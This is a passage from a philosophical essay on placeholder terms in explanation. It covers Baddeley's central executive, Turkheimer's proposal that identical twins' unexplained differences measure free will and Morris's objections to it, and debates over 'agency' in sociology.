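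In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver discusses "filler terms", words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" that neuroscientists use for an activity when they cannot yet say how it works. An account of a mechanism that still has such gaps is called a mechanism sketch. Researchers can hardly avoid sketches, and a sketch that clearly marks its gaps helps them decide what to study next. Craver worries that people forget a filler term was provisional and then feel that they understand something when they don't.

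Words for little agents may be especially easy to forget in this way. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as warning that talk of evolution as a contest between agents with agendas has "real heuristic power" but is hard to stop. Daniel Dennett complained that he had searched Godfrey-Smith's book for biologists misled by such talk and found none. The danger is easier to see in psychology, because a little agent inside the head could do everything the whole person does and would need just as much explaining.

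### Baddeley's little man

The psychologist Alan Baddeley put such an agent into his theory deliberately. In 1974 he and Graham Hitch proposed a model of working memory, the system people use to keep a few things in mind while they think. The model had one store for words and sounds and another for images and positions. They assigned everything else, including attention and decisions, to a "central executive". Baddeley admits that this was virtually a homunculus, a little man in the head who did all the clever things the stores could not do.

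The usual objection to the homunculus is that this little man would need a smaller man inside his own head to control him, and so on forever. Baddeley replies that a homunculus does no harm if psychologists treat it as "a marker of issues requiring explanation" and not as an explanation. Baddeley, Allen and Hitch describe the plan that followed, which was to list the abilities the homunculus needed and explain them one at a time until he had nothing left to do. Baddeley's 1996 list had four abilities: focusing attention, dividing it between two tasks, switching from one task to another, and linking working memory with long-term memory.

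Some of the clearest results came from a 1986 experiment on divided attention, which Logie carried out with Baddeley and others and describes in *Retiring the central executive* (2016). Healthy young adults, healthy older adults and people with Alzheimer's disease repeated strings of digits while following a moving target on a screen with a stylus. The researchers first set each task at the hardest level the person could manage when doing only that task. If people had a single supply of attention, doing both together ought to have been close to impossible. But both healthy groups performed at about 80 to 85% of their usual level, and the older adults lost no more than the young. The patients' performance fell by about 40%.

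In 2004 Logie and his colleagues tested whether the patients struggled with two tasks at once only because a damaged brain copes badly with anything hard. They varied the difficulty of each task, and the patients had the same extra trouble with doing both at once whether the tasks were easy or hard. This suggests that the disease impairs a specific ability. This ability may not belong to a separate coordinator in the brain. Logie cites a 2014 study by Nijboer and colleagues, in which people did worse at two tasks together when both used the same brain areas, and hardly worse when the tasks used different areas. The researchers found no area that specialised in managing the pair.

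Baddeley and his colleagues asked people to work down a column of digits, adding one to the first, subtracting one from the second, and so on. This was much slower than only adding or only subtracting, as expected if an executive had to change the instructions each time. Surprisingly, though, simply repeating a word aloud disrupted the switching almost as much as a demanding second task did. People had been using inner speech to keep track of which operation came next, saying "plus, minus, plus" under their breath. In the theory, this was the little man's job. When the researchers printed the signs on the answer sheet, repeating a word no longer disrupted the switching.

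The link with long-term memory forced a bigger change. People can repeat about five unrelated words but about fifteen when the words form a sentence, so they must be combining sounds with meanings somewhere. In 2000 Baddeley added a store, the episodic buffer, to hold the combinations, and assumed that the executive controlled all access to it. Counting backwards in threes keeps the executive busy, so if he was right, it should make it especially hard to remember which colour went with which shape. Counting did impair this kind of memory, but no more than it impaired memory for colours or shapes alone. Later experiments with sentences gave a similar result. Baddeley gave up the idea that the executive does the combining, and now regards the buffer as essentially passive.

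Akira Miyake and colleagues made the best-known attempt to divide up the executive in 2000. They tested 137 students on shifting between tasks, updating what one has in mind, and inhibiting a habitual response. They used three tasks for each ability and estimated the ability from what its three tasks had in common. The correlations between the abilities ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, where 0 would mean they were unrelated and 1 that they were the same. Miyake and colleagues concluded that the abilities overlap but are distinct. None of the three accounted for how well the students did two tasks at once, so the list left out the ability from which Baddeley had learned so much about Alzheimer's disease.

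Later research only partly supported the division into updating, shifting and inhibition. In 2012 Miyake and Naomi Friedman reported that all the tasks drew on one common ability, and that updating and shifting each involved something extra but inhibition did not. In 2018 Justin Karr and colleagues reviewed 46 samples and reanalysed the data from some of them. No way of dividing the abilities fitted consistently. The best for adults was similar to Miyake and Friedman's, but it met the usual standards in only about 42% of the samples the team simulated. They suspected that journals had favoured neat results from studies that were too small.

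Logie suggests that the common ability may only reflect how efficiently different parts of the brain communicate, in which case it is not the little man under a new name. He thinks that control arises from many functions working together, and that psychologists can now give the central executive "a dignified retirement". In *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (2021), Baddeley still describes the central executive as an overall system for controlling attention, twenty-five years after he listed the functions he hoped to remove from it.

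The project is therefore unfinished, and psychologists still disagree about how many parts the executive has. But they have learned a good deal, including that some of their guesses were wrong. They were finding out how people divide their attention and switch between tasks, and nothing they found suggests that people don't really do these things.

### Telling a useful placeholder from an idle one

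These cases suggest four criteria. A placeholder is useful for explaining behaviour to the extent that the people who use it can:

1. name a rival explanation that it rules out;
2. find evidence for it other than the behaviour that they want it to explain;
3. say what change to it would change the behaviour, and in which direction;
4. say what they still need to find out about it, and what result would make them revise it or give it up.

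Mendel's factors met all four conditions. The dormitive virtue met the first, and a chemist could have used it to learn more, but the candidate in the play stopped there. Driesch's entelechy also ruled out a rival, since it implied that purely mechanical accounts of growth were false. But his evidence for it was the growth he wanted to explain, and he could not say what would happen if the entelechy were different.

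The criteria apply to how people use a word, so the same word can be useful to one person and not to another. Baddeley used "central executive" to decide which experiments to do. A psychologist who said only that a patient had lost her train of thought because her central executive had failed would explain no more than Molière's candidate did.

"He chose to" can meet the first criterion, since it rules out an accident. It can meet the second if the thief had told a friend about his plan the night before. It fails the third as it stands, and people who say it to end a conversation are not interested in the fourth. The uncle could improve the explanation by adding that the boy would never have done it had he known the owner was about to lose the shop, which would give the family something to check.

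## Can the unexplained differences between identical twins be free will?

Suppose the thief and his honest brother had been identical twins, with the same genes as well as the same parents, home and school. "He chose to" might then seem a better explanation of the theft, because the usual alternatives would be the same for both brothers. The American psychologist Eric Turkheimer has proposed that the size of such differences between identical twins is a measure of human agency. Damien Morris, a researcher at King's College London, calls this "free-will-by-subtraction", since it equates agency with whatever remains after researchers subtract the effects of genes and family.

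### How twin researchers divide up a trait

Twin researchers start with the variance of a trait in some population and split it into three fractions. A is the fraction that goes with genetic differences. C is the fraction that goes with the shared environment, meaning whatever makes children of the same family alike apart from their genes. E is everything else, which researchers call the nonshared environment. The fractions have to add up to the whole:

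A + C + E = 1.

Identical twins have the same genes and the same family, so only E can make them differ. Their correlation, r(MZ), is therefore A + C. Fraternal twins also have the same family, but on average they share only half of the genetic differences that count towards A, so their correlation, r(DZ), is A/2 + C. Subtracting one correlation from the other leaves A/2. This gives

A = 2 × (r(MZ) − r(DZ)), C = 2 × r(DZ) − r(MZ), and E = 1 − r(MZ).

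The estimates of A and C depend on debatable assumptions, for instance that fraternal twins have environments as similar as those of identical twins. The estimate of E doesn't depend on that assumption, because its formula doesn't use data from fraternal twins.

Suppose researchers give many pairs of twins a questionnaire about stealing. The scores correlate at 0.60 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins. Then A is 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.50, C is (2 × 0.35) − 0.60 = 0.10, and E is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

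Suppose the researchers ask everyone the same questions a week later, and the two sets of answers correlate at only 0.80. If nobody's habits changed in that week, a fifth of the variance is error, such as thefts that people forgot on one occasion and remembered on the other. One twin's memory lapses don't match the other's, so all of this error ends up in E. Removing it leaves 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 for the real differences within pairs. The total variance also falls, from 1 to 0.80, so the corrected value of E is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, more than a third lower than the original 0.40.

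The remaining differences may not come from the environment in the ordinary sense either. In *Nonshared environment* (2022), the behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin reports that a thirty-year search for systematic causes, especially in how parents treat their children, did not find them. He suggests that much of the difference might instead come from noise inside the body, such as mutations that arise in some of a person's cells, or from the twins' different perceptions of their experiences.

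### The gloomy prospect

In *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000), Turkheimer summed up what twin and adoption studies had found. All human behavioural traits are heritable to some degree, growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes, and a substantial part of the variation comes from neither. This last part accounted for roughly half of the differences among siblings.

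Researchers had hoped to trace those differences to particular events that happened to only one sibling. Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed 43 studies that had tried, and the measured events explained a median of less than 2% of the variation. Turkheimer thought this was because the same event can affect two siblings differently. Their parents' divorce, for example, might make one cautious and the other reckless. The divorce would then add to E even though both siblings lived through it, and a researcher who listed only the events that happened to one of them would miss it.

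In 1987, Plomin and Denise Daniels suggested that the important events might be accidents and illnesses with no pattern to them. They called this a "gloomy prospect" and hoped it was false. Turkheimer later said it was true, but he thought it was gloomy only for social scientists. He wrote that nobody would want to live in a world where it turned out to be false.

Turkheimer developed this into a theory of agency in *Genetics and human agency* (2011), a short comment on an article about how people think about genes. Morris (2025), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, quotes its central claim: "The nonshared environment, in a phrase, is free will." Turkheimer credited the idea to a 1997 talk by Vincent Sarich. He said he meant "an embodied free will, tethered to biology", not a soul exempt from the laws of physics.

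His motive was reasonable. Most people think a man is more responsible for a life of crime than for being short, and Turkheimer wanted a number that would agree with them. He rejected heritability for this purpose because it depends on the population. Among cloned animals on very different diets, the heritability of body size is zero, and among genetically varied animals in identical conditions it is one. He proposed using E instead, and listed estimates of it for several traits. Morris reports these four:

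| Trait | Share of variance in E |
|---|---|
| Personality | 0.6 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.5 |
| Criminality | 0.4 |
| Intelligence | 0.2 |

Turkheimer found the order plausible as a ranking of how much control people have over each trait. He noted that weight came above height, personality above intelligence, and depression above schizophrenia.

He excluded measurement error from the part of E he counted as free will, so the bad questionnaire is not an objection to his view. He also excluded "exogenous" differences, such as parents treating one twin worse than the other. But Morris argues that this exclusion covers only events that researchers have measured. By Turkheimer's own figures, such events explain less than 3% of the differences on average, so almost all of E is still attributed to agency.

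### Accidents

Morris's simplest objection is that much of what makes twins different is nobody's choice. If lightning strikes one twin and damages his brain, his test scores will fall below his brother's, and the difference will be counted in E. The same is true if a drunk driver hits a twin on her bicycle. Few studies of intelligence record lightning strikes, so Turkheimer's exclusion wouldn't remove this difference, and the injured twin's low score would count as a product of his free will.

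Turkheimer could reply that he would exclude the lightning if he knew about it, but he would then have to exclude every other outside event he knew about, and he has no reason to think that unrecorded events are any different. How much of E counted as free will would depend on how thorough the questionnaire was. Morris calls this a "God-of-the-gaps theory of free will".

Some of E reflects what people do. Morris gives the example of a twin who runs faster than his brother because he trains harder. But E doesn't separate training from chance events such as a lightning strike, and one life often contains both. Plomin and Daniels quote Charles Darwin, who wrote that the voyage of the *Beagle* decided his whole career and yet depended on his uncle offering to drive him thirty miles to Shrewsbury. Darwin was lucky to get the lift, but what he made of five years of travel was largely his own work.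 If he had had an identical twin who stayed at home, a twin study would have assigned the entire difference between them to E.

Kathryn Paige Harden, a psychologist who trained with Turkheimer, saw part of this problem. In a 2021 review she called E "the free-will coefficient", but in her book *The Genetic Lottery*, published the same year, she described it more carefully as an upper bound on agency. She reasoned that brain development involves a good deal of randomness, which makes twins differ without either of them doing anything. As Morris notes, if this randomness accounts for most of E, very little is left for agency, and Harden herself wrote that there was "remarkably little territory left" for personal responsibility.

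Morris objects to another of Harden's illustrations, in which two drops of water start from the same place and run off in different directions. Tiny differences in the surface decide which way each drop goes, and nobody thinks the drops have agency. This objection seems right, but he is less fair when he accuses her of quietly rejecting determinism. Harden asked how differently your life might go if you started again with the same genes and early environment, and answered that you might not have divorced. Morris replies that in a deterministic universe you would divorce every time. But Harden fixed only the person's starting point, not the state of the whole universe. Identical twins start from much the same point and meet different people, so one of them can marry badly even if determinism is true.

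A deeper problem with calling E an upper bound is that it leaves out choices both twins make alike. Suppose both twins are tempted by the till. Each thinks about how much the owner trusts him, decides that stealing from her would be rotten, and leaves the money alone. They have acted on purpose and for reasons, but because they acted alike, their decisions add nothing to E. If the twins in every pair acted alike, r(MZ) would be 1 for any trait that varied between families, and E would be zero. On Turkheimer's measure, none of these people would have any agency over whether they stole.

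E can also be high when someone else is choosing for people. If a headteacher tossed a coin to decide which twin of each pair to put in a class full of bullies, E would probably rise for anxiety and fighting, but the twins would have no more control over their lives. Since E can be low even when people choose carefully, it is an upper bound on agency only if nothing a person does because of their genes or upbringing can count as their own doing. That is an incompatibilist assumption about what agency requires, and twin studies provide no evidence for it.

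### Averages and rankings

Even if E measured something like agency across a population, it would not apply to any particular person. Suppose that in ninety-nine out of a hundred pairs, the twins have the same score on an intelligence test, and in the remaining pair the scores differ only because a car hit one twin. E for the population is then a little above zero, but it would be wrong to read it as the share of their own intelligence that any of these people control. Morris points out that responsibility is nearly always a question about individuals. A court wants to know whether this defendant could have controlled himself, and it can't learn that from an average over thousands of Australians or Swedes.

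The ranking of traits has more embarrassing results. Sexual orientation is at 0.5 and criminality at 0.4, so if E measures control, people have more control over whom they are attracted to than over whether they commit crimes. Yet when one identical twin is gay and the other is straight, nobody thinks they made different decisions about whom to find attractive. Turkheimer never said that people control attraction more than crime. He compared three other pairs of traits but not this one, though he did write of whether people can "choose their own sexual orientation". Morris says that Turkheimer invites his readers to draw the conclusion. That is uncharitable, since Turkheimer may not have noticed it, and Morris grants that Turkheimer opposes treating homosexuality as a disorder. But the conclusion follows from the measure whether or not Turkheimer intended it.

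The figure for criminality needs checking, because Morris gives it as 0.4 when he discusses the ranking and as 0.5 a few paragraphs later, when he jokes that the theory makes the drunk driver only half responsible. At 0.5, crime and sexual orientation would tie. More importantly, according to a note to his copy of the table, the study Turkheimer used, a 2002 review by Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman, covered many kinds of antisocial behaviour, and E for criminality alone was only 0.25.

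The lower figure makes the comparison with sexual orientation worse for Turkheimer, and it also threatens the contrast with height that he set out to defend. Morris cites a Swedish estimate of 77% for the heritability of men's height, which leaves at most 0.23 for E. If criminality is at 0.25, then by this measure men have about as much control over being criminals as over being short. Other data support him better. A Swedish study of violent crime estimated heritability at about 55% and the effect of families at below 15%, which leaves at least 0.30. It would be strange if a man's responsibility for robbing a shop depended on which of these studies was better.

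E also changes over time. Morris, Stuart Ritchie and Plomin followed more than 10,000 pairs of British twins from the age of 2 to 16, and found that the nonshared share of the variation in intelligence rose by 28 percentage points. For adult height, a large international analysis found that the nonshared share fell during the twentieth century. Morris uses these results to argue that Turkheimer can't consistently dismiss heritability for varying between populations and then rely on a number that also varies. They also count directly against reading E as control. People born late in the century did not have less say over their height than their grandparents had. A more likely explanation for the decline is that illness and hunger became less likely to stunt one twin and not the other.

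Turkheimer's claims about free will also conflict arithmetically. He insists that heritability does not limit anyone's freedom. In his blog post *Jayman on the Three Laws of Behavior Genetics*, for example, he says that studies finding dog ownership heritable do not show that we have less free will about owning dogs. But he also says there that the nonshared environment is "the location of free will". The nonshared environment's share of the variance (E) equals 1 − A − C, so if heritability (A) rises and the shared environment's share (C) stays the same, E has to fall by the same amount. Turkheimer therefore has to give up either the claim that heritability leaves freedom untouched or the claim that E is where freedom is. The second seems the better one to give up.

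### Mice and fish

Clones offer a cleaner test than human twins because researchers can control how they live. Julia Freund and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of Individuality in Genetically Identical Mice*, kept 40 inbred mice together in one large, varied enclosure and tracked their movements for about three months. The mice became less alike as they got older. Some roamed widely while others kept to a smaller area, and those that roamed more grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory.

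These mice lived together, so a small early difference could have grown as they reacted to one another, and one might say that each mouse shaped its own life. David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf tried to remove such social effects in *Behavioural Individuality in Clonal Fish Arises Despite Near-Identical Rearing Conditions* (2017). They used the Amazon molly, a small fish whose females produce genetically identical daughters without using a male's genes. They kept some of the fish alone from birth in standardised tanks. These fish still developed consistent differences in behaviour, and fish that had first spent time in company differed from one another no more than the isolated ones did.

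In the twin model, A is zero for these mollies because they all have the same genes, and C is zero because they all have the same standard upbringing. E therefore accounts for all the variation and equals 1. If E measured free will, a clonal fish alone in a tank would have complete free will over how much it swam, and more control over its behaviour than any human has over any trait in Turkheimer's table.

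He could answer that his measure applies only to people, or only to populations with normal genetic variety. But his proposal treated differences that genes and family don't explain as self-determination, and in the fish such differences arise without anything we would ordinarily call a decision about how to live. Perhaps no two tanks were exactly alike, or perhaps chance events in the growing brain made the fish develop differently. Either process could also operate in human twins and produce the differences we see. Human differences may still arise differently, since people deliberate and fish, as far as anyone knows, do not. But the fish show that a large residual is not a sign of deliberation.

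### Caplan's bet

The economist Bryan Caplan uses the same residual more modestly, as evidence for free will and not as a measure of it. In *Free Will and Behavioral Genetics*, a Bet On It post first published on Econlib in 2009, he argues that if genes and measurable environments fully accounted for people's choices, everyone would count this as support for determinism, so the harder choices are to account for, the stronger the case for free will must be. The residual, E, is typically about half of the variance. Caplan writes that someone who believes in free will can say that the good twin and the evil twin made different choices, while the determinist has to ask for "a blank check" and promise to find the hidden causes later.

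His logic is sound as far as it goes. If one result would make a theory more likely, its opposite must make the theory less likely. But the two effects can have very different sizes. Let F be the hypothesis that people have undetermined free will, let D be determinism, and let L be the finding that E is large. By Bayes's rule,

odds of F against D after the finding = odds before × P(L given F)/P(L given D).

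Suppose that E had a 10% chance of being tiny if determinism were true, and only a 1% chance if people had free will. Someone who started at even odds and learned that E was tiny should become about 91% confident of determinism. If they learned instead that E was large, their confidence in free will should rise only from 50% to about 52%, because a large E is just 1.1 times as likely under free will as under determinism (0.99/0.90). Caplan's determinists could then reasonably treat a tiny E as strong evidence for their view and a large E as only weak evidence against it.

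The 10% is also far too generous. A determinist who knows about respondents' memory errors, lightning strikes and the fish raised alone should be almost certain that E will be large. P(L given F) can't be more than 1, so the ratio can't be more than 1/P(L given D). If the determinist gives L a probability of 0.999, a large E can favour free will by a factor of at most about 1.001.

It is also unclear whether free will predicts a large E. Caplan says that free will concerns what people could do, not what they will do. Everyone can predict that he won't shave his head tomorrow, but he thinks he could. In that case free people might be entirely predictable, and twins with the same tastes might freely make the same choices all their lives. A third hypothesis, that the world contains real chance but nobody has free will, would also predict a large E. So even if a large E were strong evidence against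 determinism, it would not favour free will over chance.

Caplan says his main reason for believing in free will is introspection. He offers the twin data chiefly as a challenge to determinists who would have boasted if E had been small. His complaint about them is fair. But both sides ask us to accept an explanation without its details, since Caplan doesn't say why the twins chose differently.

### Does it matter whether anyone knows the causes?

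Turkheimer accepts that the differences have causes. He and Waldron wrote that something in the environment must be making siblings different, and he has said that psychology might one day explain more of these differences. Morris thinks this makes his position unstable. If unknown causes produce the differences, the differences are not undetermined in the way libertarians require. And if known causes reduce agency, unknown ones should reduce it too. Turkheimer can keep treating the residual as freedom only if causes start to limit us when someone discovers them. Morris calls this view "epistemic libertarianism".

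Morris's best evidence is a series of Twitter posts by Turkheimer from 2022. Turkheimer said that we are born with genetic constraints on our personalities, but that people without an identical twin can never know what theirs are, and that this is how one can accept behaviour genetics "without determinism". Morris replies with the documentary *Three Identical Strangers*, about triplets who grew up apart and found one another at nineteen. Meeting his brothers may have told each man something about how his genes had shaped him, but it did not change how much they had shaped him up to then.

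The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whom Morris quotes, says that how much we know about the causes of someone's choice "can obviously have no bearing" on how responsible they are. He says the mistake is to infer that a choice is partly uncaused from the fact that we are partly ignorant of its causes. Moore's point is hard to reject, because if it were wrong, a burglar would become less to blame whenever researchers learned more about what caused his choice.

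Moore's point concerns what observers don't know, but what the person himself knows can matter a great deal. A man who learns that he has a family history of alcoholism may decide never to drink, and learning about this cause seems to have given him more control over his life. A theory that treats unexplained variation as freedom would imply that the discovery made him less free.

On a kinder reading, Turkheimer may care less about where actions come from than about what other people can do with a forecast of them. In *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, Aftab's interview with him after his book *Understanding the Nature–Nurture Debate* came out in November 2024, Turkheimer called the failure to trace behaviour to particular genes and experiences "a bulwark against determinism". He added that he didn't think people would want to live in a world where scientists could predict how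 they would turn out. That worry is sensible, because an employer or a judge with such a forecast might treat a child as a criminal before she had done anything. But it concerns privacy and fair treatment, and a person whom nobody can predict might still have very little control over herself.

In the same interview, Turkheimer said it is an "illusion" to think the parts of the twin model correspond to causal processes. In his view, they are ways of sorting the similarities among relatives, and development mixes genes and experience throughout. This is as good a reason to doubt that E is the work of the self as it is to doubt that A is the work of genes alone. He described divorce as the end of a long, nearly random path that a person's goals, genes and surroundings all influence. A person's goals can influence that path whether or not their twin shares them, so this account of agency does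 not need the residual.

The journal that published Morris's three articles invited Turkheimer and Harden to reply, but both declined. The geneticist Peter Visscher, who had agreed to sum up the exchange, therefore had only Morris's side to discuss. Visscher (2026), in *In Defence of Behavioral Genetics*, says that he had never come across the idea of linking twin correlations to free will, and that at face value it seems "rather far-fetched". He finds Morris's arguments cogent, but says that he is no philosopher and has not read the papers by Turkheimer that Morris criticises. He also says that anyone who examined his own publications as closely would find contradictions there too. He is not neutral, because Turkheimer once accused him of using eugenic language, as he discloses. His verdict therefore adds little support to Morris's arguments, which don't depend on it.

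### Looking for agency inside the residual

Gena Gorlin and Schuur published a more promising version of the idea in 2019. *Genetics and Human Agency*, Turkheimer's (2019) introduction to a special issue of a journal, summarises their paper. Gorlin and Schuur question whether the nonshared environment must be random just because it is unpredictable. They suggest that some of it may come from people taking responsibility for the course of their own lives, a quality they call "cognitive integrity". Turkheimer took this as support for his own view and wrote that, for individual people, the gloomy prospect "is human agency".

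But the suggestion works better without the subtraction. Cognitive integrity could be a useful placeholder, like Baddeley's central executive, because psychologists could try to measure it. They might test identical twins at fifteen and see whether the twin who thinks harder about his decisions is less likely than his brother to have a drinking problem at twenty-five. They might then teach the skill to one twin from each pair, chosen at random, and see whether his drinking changes. If neither study found a difference, Gorlin and Schuur would have reason to revise the idea.

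If the training worked, the trained twins would be better than their brothers at deciding what to do and sticking to it, even though a coin toss had decided which twin took the course. Psychologists would then have explained some of the difference between the twins by something that deserves to be called agency, and less of that difference would be left unexplained. Anyone who equates agency with the unexplained part would have to say that the trained twins had lost some of theirs.

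## Is "agency" in sociology and criminology more than what structure leaves unexplained?

Sociologists subtract different things than twin researchers do, but they can end up with a similar remainder. They begin with structure, the parts of society that a person can hardly change alone, such as the class system, laws, schools and shared norms. Agency is then whatever structure doesn't explain. Suppose a quarter of the boys from a poor district have a criminal record by age twenty, compared with a tenth from a rich one. A sociologist might attribute the gap to structure and say that the boys from the poor district who stayed out of trouble had exercised agency.

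The Open University teaches structure and agency through two extremes, and describes the agency-driven extreme as the view that "there are always options and conscious decisions to be made". It notes that most social scientists work somewhere in between. But even they get an odd result if they treat agency as whatever structure leaves unexplained. They would have to credit agency to the boys who did not behave as the figures predicted and deny it to those who did, although one of the latter may have planned a burglary for weeks.

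### How agency became the remainder

Talcott Parsons, whose theories dominated mid-twentieth-century American sociology, gave agency a place in *The Structure of Social Action* (1937). He thought every action involves the conditions a person faces, the goals and norms that guide him, and the "effort" that connects the two. In *What Is Agency?* (1998), Emirbayer and Mische trace this idea to Immanuel Kant, who put freedom outside the order of causes. They complain that Parsons never worked out what effort consists of, which left the term a placeholder and agency a "black box".

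Talcott Parsons's later work explained behaviour mostly by norms and institutions, and critics felt that people had disappeared from the theory. In 1964, George Homans urged sociologists to "bring men back in". According to Dépelteau's *Relational Thinking* (2008), many of them still treated structures as external things that constrain people, but added agency so that structures would not determine everything. In Anthony Giddens's 1984 version, a person has agency over an event if he "could, at any phase in a given sequence of conduct, have acted differently".

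Stapleton (2018), in *Institutions In/Cognito*, argues that sociologists use agency as a caveat, which relieves the fear of determinism that their own findings arouse. They can make this caveat by saying that structure is not everything, without saying what else there is. Hitlin and Elder (2007), in *Time, Self, and The Curiously Abstract Concept of Agency*, likewise complain that sociologists use the word as a placeholder and define it differently from one project to the next.

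### Could any evidence show that someone chose?

Steven Loyal and Barry Barnes argued in *"Agency" as a Red Herring in Social Theory* (2001) that no evidence could distinguish chosen actions from determined ones.

Giddens's definition is hard to apply because it depends on whether a person could have acted otherwise. If a man goes to work in the same coal mine as his father, an observer can see him go, but not whether he could have done something else at that moment. Comparing him with his brother doesn't help. If the brother becomes a teacher, a believer in agency will say that each man chose, and a determinist will say that some difference between them, perhaps one nobody has measured, led them to different jobs. If the brother also becomes a miner, the determinist will point to the shortage of other jobs, and the believer in agency will say that both men chose to stay. Asking the men doesn't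 settle the matter either, because one who says he had no choice may be making excuses, and one who says he chose may not know what influenced him.

Each side can therefore describe every outcome in its own terms. Sorting actions into chosen and determined adds nothing to what a theory predicts. Loyal and Barnes concluded that the distinction is of no use in sociological theory.

Their argument doesn't support the view that structure determines everything, since nobody could observe that either. John Levi Martin makes a related point in "Agency Between Freedom/Action and Determinism/Structure", his chapter in *The Future of Agency* (2025). The collection also includes two chapters by Axel van den Berg and Emre Amasyalı on why and how sociologists use the word "agency". Martin finds their case that it adds little to sociologists' understanding persuasive, though not yet definitive. But he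 objects that they treat determinism as the sounder idea. He thinks the two ideas are equally paradoxical, and that a critic can't reject one and keep the other.

*Free will, determinism and the "problem" of structure and agency* (Pleasants, 2018) separates two senses of "could have acted differently". In the categorical sense, the miner might have acted differently even if everything up to that moment had been exactly the same. Loyal and Barnes are right about this sense, because nobody can run the moment again. Pleasants is sure it is the sense Giddens had in mind. In the counterfactual sense, the miner would have acted differently if his beliefs or desires had been different. Researchers can investigate this, for example by telling a randomly chosen half of the young men in the village about apprenticeships in the next town and seeing whether fewer of them go down the mine than in the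 other half.

### Police Battalion 101

Pleasants applies this to Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 ordinary German men. During sixteen months in occupied Poland in 1942 and 1943, they shot 38,000 Jews and sent another 45,000 to the death camp at Treblinka. Their commander had told them that they would not be punished for refusing to kill. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that 10 to 20% refused.

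Browning and the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen drew on the same evidence and agreed on most of these facts, but explained them differently. Browning thinks most of the men had no wish to commit genocide and gave in to pressure to obey and conform. Goldhagen thinks most believed Jews were a mortal threat and killed willingly. Scholars often treat the disagreement between their books as one between structure and agency.

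As Pleasants points out, both explanations are causal, and either could be true whether or not determinism is. They differ over what would have prevented the killings. Browning's implies that most of the men would not have taken part without the pressure of the unit, while Goldhagen's implies that most would not have taken part without their beliefs about Jews, whatever the pressure. Historians can look for evidence of what the men believed and how hard they found it to refuse, though they may never find enough to decide between the two explanations.

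Pleasants is less convincing when he says that if the men did hold the beliefs Goldhagen describes, the prime mover was their own autonomous agency. Goldhagen says the men absorbed those beliefs from German society, which taught them to want to kill. Browning thinks society pushed reluctant men into killing, but even on his account the policemen loaded and aimed their rifles on purpose. So Browning and Goldhagen disagree about the men's motives and where those motives came from, and a reader can follow the whole dispute without attributing the massacres to either structure or agency.

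### Holding people answerable

A year before the attack he wrote with Loyal, Barnes (2000) argued in *Understanding agency* that people use the language of choice to hold one another answerable. This would account for why they keep saying "he chose to" even if it explains little. Suppose a nurse misses a shift without ringing the ward, and a colleague tells her, "You could have rung." The colleague is asking for an explanation or an apology, not proposing a theory about what caused the silence. If the nurse cares what her colleagues think of her, she will probably ring next time. Barnes held that people are very sensitive to one another's approval, and that this sensitivity enables them to live and work together. Nothing in the process has to be uncaused, and the colleague's complaint is itself a cause of what the nurse does next.

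On this account, the uncle who said "he chose to" was holding his nephew responsible for the theft, so it would be unfair to judge the remark as a failed psychological explanation. This fits ordinary speech quite well, since people seldom say that someone chose to do something unless they have credit or blame in mind.

But the practice has limits. Nobody would say "You could have rung" to a nurse who had spent the night unconscious. The complaint makes sense only if she could have understood what her colleagues expected and acted on it. These are real abilities, and people have them to different degrees. Barnes gave up agency as Giddens defined it, but his account still relies on agency in the ordinary sense of acting on purpose and for reasons.

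Fuchs (2001), in *Beyond Agency*, gives the observer a larger role. He thinks the debate has made no progress because sociologists treat agency and structure as opposite natural kinds. He describes them instead as temporary ends of a continuum, and as frames that different observers use for different purposes. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. She may say the manager decided against her, while the manager says the rules left him no choice. A historian might write that the bank chose to be cautious that year.

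Sociologists have good reason to ask why people use one frame rather than another, but this can't replace asking who is right. If the bank's rules allowed the manager to approve the loan, he had a choice in the sense that mattered to the customer, even if he found it useful to deny it.

### Saying what agency consists of

Other sociologists have tried to explain what agency consists of. Emirbayer and Mische divide it into three orientations: people draw on habits from the past, imagine possible futures, and judge what the present situation calls for. Suppose a woman loses her job at a factory. She first applies to other factories because that is the work she knows. Then she imagines becoming an electrician. When she finds that the training college charges fees, she decides to work nights and train during the day.

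Emirbayer and Mische argue that earlier theorists mistook one part of agency for the whole. Giddens and the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu concentrated on routine, and rational choice theorists on goals. James Coleman, for example, explained actions by the consequences people expected from them. Emirbayer and Mische grant that this method predicts an impressive range of social phenomena, but object that it leaves out how people come to imagine and weigh their options.

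Their scheme describes the woman's decision far better than "she exercised agency" does, but it is less clear whether it explains the decision. If she had stayed in factory work, one could have called that habit. Since every action draws on all three orientations to some degree, the scheme rules out very little. It would rule out more if researchers said beforehand which orientation should dominate. For example, they might predict that people whose factory closes without warning will rely less on habit than people who leave one job for another, and then interview both groups.

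Hitlin and Elder also sort agency by how far ahead a person is looking. They begin with existential agency, the basic human capacity to start an action, which underlies the others. Pragmatic agency is what people use when a routine breaks down and they have to improvise. Identity agency is acting as a role such as parent or soldier requires, and life-course agency is shaping one's life over years. They link these types to things psychologists already measure, such as self-efficacy, a person's belief that he can do what he sets out to do. *Agency as a Sociological Variable*, a 2009 review of such measures, discusses six concepts that sociologists could use. In *Curiously Footnoted Conceptualizations of Agency*, Hitlin (2025) replied to van den Berg and Amasyalı that they had overlooked this part of the discipline, which treats agency as a matter of probabilities.

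These measures need careful handling because believing that one is in control is different from being in control. A released prisoner who is sure he will find work may be mistaken, while another who expects every employer to turn him away may have judged his town correctly. The second man's low score would then reflect structure as much as his own character.

The British sociologist Margaret Archer locates agency in reflexivity, the "internal conversation" in which people consider what they care about and what their circumstances allow. She insists on distinguishing agency from structure, because "constraints require something to constrain". Two tenants may face the same rent increase. After thinking it over, one moves in with her sister and the other takes on extra shifts. Archer would say that the housing market created the problem and each tenant's reflection helped determine her response.

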